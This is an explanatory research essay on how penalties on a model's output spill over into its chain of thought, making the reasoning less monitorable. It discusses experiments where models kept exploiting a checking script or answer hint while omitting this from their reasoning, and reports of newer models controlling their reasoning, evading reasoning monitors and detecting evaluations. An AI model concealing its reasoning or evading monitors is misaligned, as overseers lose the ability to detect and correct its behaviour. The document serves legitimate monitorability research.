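average of R(o) × [ ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(o | x, z) ]

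The reasoning term, ∇ log p(z | x), makes the reasoning more likely. The output term, ∇ log p(o | x, z), makes the output more likely given that reasoning. The reward multiplies both terms, so a well-rewarded output also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. This is how rewards for right answers teach a model to reason better, but a penalty on the output also affects the reasoning through the same term.

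In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) call the result "feedback spillover", a change in the reasoning caused by a reward or penalty computed on the output alone. They derive two forms of it from this formula.

Conditional spillover comes from the reasoning term. In an invented example, a model always solves its task by reading the answer from a file. It earns 1 for solving the task and loses 1 if its output mentions the file. The output mentions the file 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. Reasoning that mentions the file therefore earns 0.4 on average and reasoning that omits it earns 0.9, so training favours omitting it, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

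This pressure fades if the model learns to keep the file out of its output regardless of what its reasoning says, because both kinds of reasoning then earn a reward of 1. But the reasoning may already have changed by then, and the reward would not change it back.

Parametric spillover comes from the output term, because the same weights usually produce both texts. A small update of size η on the output term changes the probability of some reasoning z′ by about

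change in log p(z′ | x) ≈ η R(o) × [ ∇ log p(z′ | x) · ∇ log p(o | x, z) ]

where R(o) is now the reward relative to the average. The dot in the brackets is a dot product, which is positive when the same changes to the weights make both texts more likely. A sentence about the file probably depends on many of the same weights in the reasoning as in the output. Penalising it in the output then makes it less likely in the reasoning too.

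### Penalising the output in three settings

Drori and colleagues tested for spillover in three settings, using open Qwen language models. The reward was 1 or 0 for the task, minus a penalty for some property of the output. They measured monitorability by running the same check on the reasoning and recording how often it found the property. They never trained on this measurement. They averaged all results over ten runs.

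In one setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle in a computer terminal and submit its answer to a checking script. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. They penalised outputs that mentioned the script, detecting mentions with either a search for one word or a second language model. With either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the answer less often.

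In another setting, Qwen3-4B received questions whose correct answers were random, along with a hint that revealed the answer. Training penalized the model when its final output mentioned the hint. The model kept taking its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

In the remaining setting, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. Training penalized outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative, and the expanded derivative then disappeared from the reasoning as well. This does not necessarily mislead a reader, because the model can use the product rule to factor the derivative without expanding it. Drori and colleagues accept that the model greatly changed how it reasons rather than concealing its reasoning.

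The other two settings are better evidence of concealment because the model needed the behaviour to succeed but did not mention it in its reasoning. For the same reason, they differ from much of ordinary training, where a model can often avoid a penalty by giving up the behaviour.

In earlier experiments by the same group, using a version of the terminal task with a judge, the penalty lowered the average pass rate by 11 percentage points after 10,000 attempts. One run continued to 40,000 attempts and reached a pass rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs. The penalty that the judge would have given that run's reasoning, had it counted, fell to 0.05. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that longer training can recover the lost performance without restoring the reasoning.

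Drori and colleagues did not have to search for settings that showed the effect. Whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose, they also found less of the penalised content in the reasoning. Spillover is therefore easy to produce in small models trained on one narrow task. These results don't establish how large it is in the largest models, which train on many tasks and rewards at once, and they recommend that developers measure it there.

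### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

Drori and colleagues tried one mitigation for each of the two forms of spillover. The reward is R = T + P, where T is the task reward and P is the output penalty, written as a negative number.

**Reward targeting** applies the penalty only to the words of the output. The update becomes

average of T × ∇ log p(z | x) + (T + P) × ∇ log p(o | x, z)

Training still rewards the reasoning for leading to a right answer, but not for leading to an output that avoids the penalty. In the invented example, both kinds of reasoning now receive a reward of 1, so training no longer favours leaving out the file. This removes conditional spillover, but parametric spillover remains because the penalty still changes weights that the reasoning uses.

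**Mind and Face**, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed, uses two separate models:

1. The mind reads the prompt and writes the reasoning.
2. The face reads the prompt and the reasoning, and writes the output.
3. The reward for the output updates each model on the text it wrote.

The mind, which writes the reasoning, and the face, which writes the output, share no weights, so updating the face cannot change the mind. This eliminates parametric spillover. Conditional spillover remains, because the mind still receives less reward when its reasoning leads the face to write a penalised output.

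Combining the two methods trains the mind with only T × ∇ log p(z | x) and the face with the full reward. The table shows how the penalty affected the reasoning with and without this combination.

| Setting | Penalty alone | Penalty with both mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle | Fewer mentions of reading the answer | Spillover gone, training reward still high |
| Polynomials | Expanded derivative vanished | Derivative mostly back, same training reward |
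| Questions with hints | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, but training reward close to zero |

In the first two settings, the mitigations improved monitorability, and task performance matched or exceeded that of ordinary training with the penalty. In the setting with hints, each mitigation used alone preserved mentions of the hints but lowered the training reward, so a developer would have to choose between better performance and readable reasoning.

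Concept bottleneck models help explain why Mind and Face alone does not remove the problem. Their two stages already have separate weights, but the models still leak under joint training. Separate weights protect the reasoning only from changes intended for the output.

Reward targeting is closer to blocking the gradient at the concept layer, but it blocks only the penalty. In the experiment with rewritten loan applications, MONA withheld all the reward for the later decision from the rewrite. Reward targeting keeps the task reward, so the mind can still learn to solve harder problems, but it can also learn any code or omission that helps the face give right answers.

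Even with both mitigations, the penalty could affect the mind indirectly. If a face that has learned never to mention a hint also became less likely to use a hint that the reasoning discusses openly, open reasoning would lead to fewer right answers, and the task reward would train the mind to reason less openly. Freezing the mind before introducing the penalty would prevent this, as freezing the first stage does in sequential training, but the mind could then no longer improve or adapt to the face. Drori and colleagues did not test a frozen mind.

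### When the rewards conflict

Spillover need not make reasoning less informative. If only right answers are rewarded, the reasoning term strengthens whatever text helps the model reach them, and that text may well be a plain account of the solution. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of training on answers that a program can verify. A task reward and a penalty on what the output mentions can therefore push the reasoning in different directions, even though neither scores it.

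*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to sort such cases in advance by classifying pairs of reward functions according to how they interact. In a favourable pair, writing reasoning that scores well also leads the model to compute the right output, so training strengthens useful reasoning. The classification agreed with experiments on two simple tasks, a coding task that involved inserting a backdoor and a task of tracking coin flips. These experiments don't show how well it would work for the mixture of rewards in a commercial model.

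Spillover also depends on whether the model needs its written reasoning. Drori and colleagues note that their results are compatible with earlier findings that models do not obscure reasoning they need for the task. In their experiments, the model omitted things it could do without writing them down, such as taking an answer from a hint. Spillover should therefore be more damaging in models that can do more without written reasoning.

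### What developers reported in 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, called monitorability potentially fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In January 2026, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommended that companies publish standard evaluations of monitorability.

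*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems from it, and how much it adds to other monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the company is fairly confident there were "no significant direct CoT [chain-of-thought] grading pressures" in training. The card still reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

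OpenAI measured this with the evaluation suite of Guan and colleagues. A second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. At most lengths of reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the reasoning, and also when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and outputs.

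Most of the loss came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning that were equal in length, but it persisted in two tests. In one of these, on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. Someone reading the reasoning would have missed the change's influence, as in Drori and colleagues' experiment with hints.

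Astra also had much more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The test measures whether a model can change its reasoning when asked, and doesn't show that Astra does so unasked. But a monitor has less reason to trust reasoning that a model can change at will.

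In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this control as low across leading models and treated the limitation as reassuring. Soon afterward, Astra's control rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models.

The card does not establish why. OpenAI's statement rules out, with some confidence, significant grading of the reasoning itself, but feedback spillover can occur without it. In the card, OpenAI also attributes part of Astra's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. If those grades penalised outputs or actions, they are the kind of reward that spilled over in the small models, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates spillover from other effects.

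Alternatively, Astra may need to write less. OpenAI found that as control rose, so did the model's ability to work without written reasoning. The card cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. That would explain the short and empty chains of thought even if outputs were never penalized. Both explanations could also apply, since a model that doesn't need to write something down can drop it under slight pressure.

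OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required it to reason in writing. In a test where OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage internal systems unnoticed, a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. These results limit the immediate danger, but the first offers less protection as fewer tasks need written reasoning.

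In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes at several stages of development. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain architectural changes. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Several of these causes don't involve scoring the reasoning, so a promise not to score it would leave them in place.

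A week later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card's overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of detecting when it is being evaluated. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such cards, expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they also have access to the model's actions. The comparison adds one more model to the trend but does not show what causes it.

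### Training the reasoning to be informative

The remedies OpenAI is investigating include training that encourages monitorability without rewarding concealment. Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe one candidate in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They add a stage at the end of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information, so it needs neither human labels nor a monitor that the model could learn to fool.

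They tested the extra stage on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The extra stage made all three easier to monitor. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

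This approach no longer leaves the reasoning alone, and it rewards mutual information, which can be a sign of leakage in concept models. Mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, whether or not a person can see why, so a private code could score as highly as a plain explanation. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the models mostly added information that monitors could read. Longer training on the same reward would be a harder test, because it would give a model more chances to find a private code.
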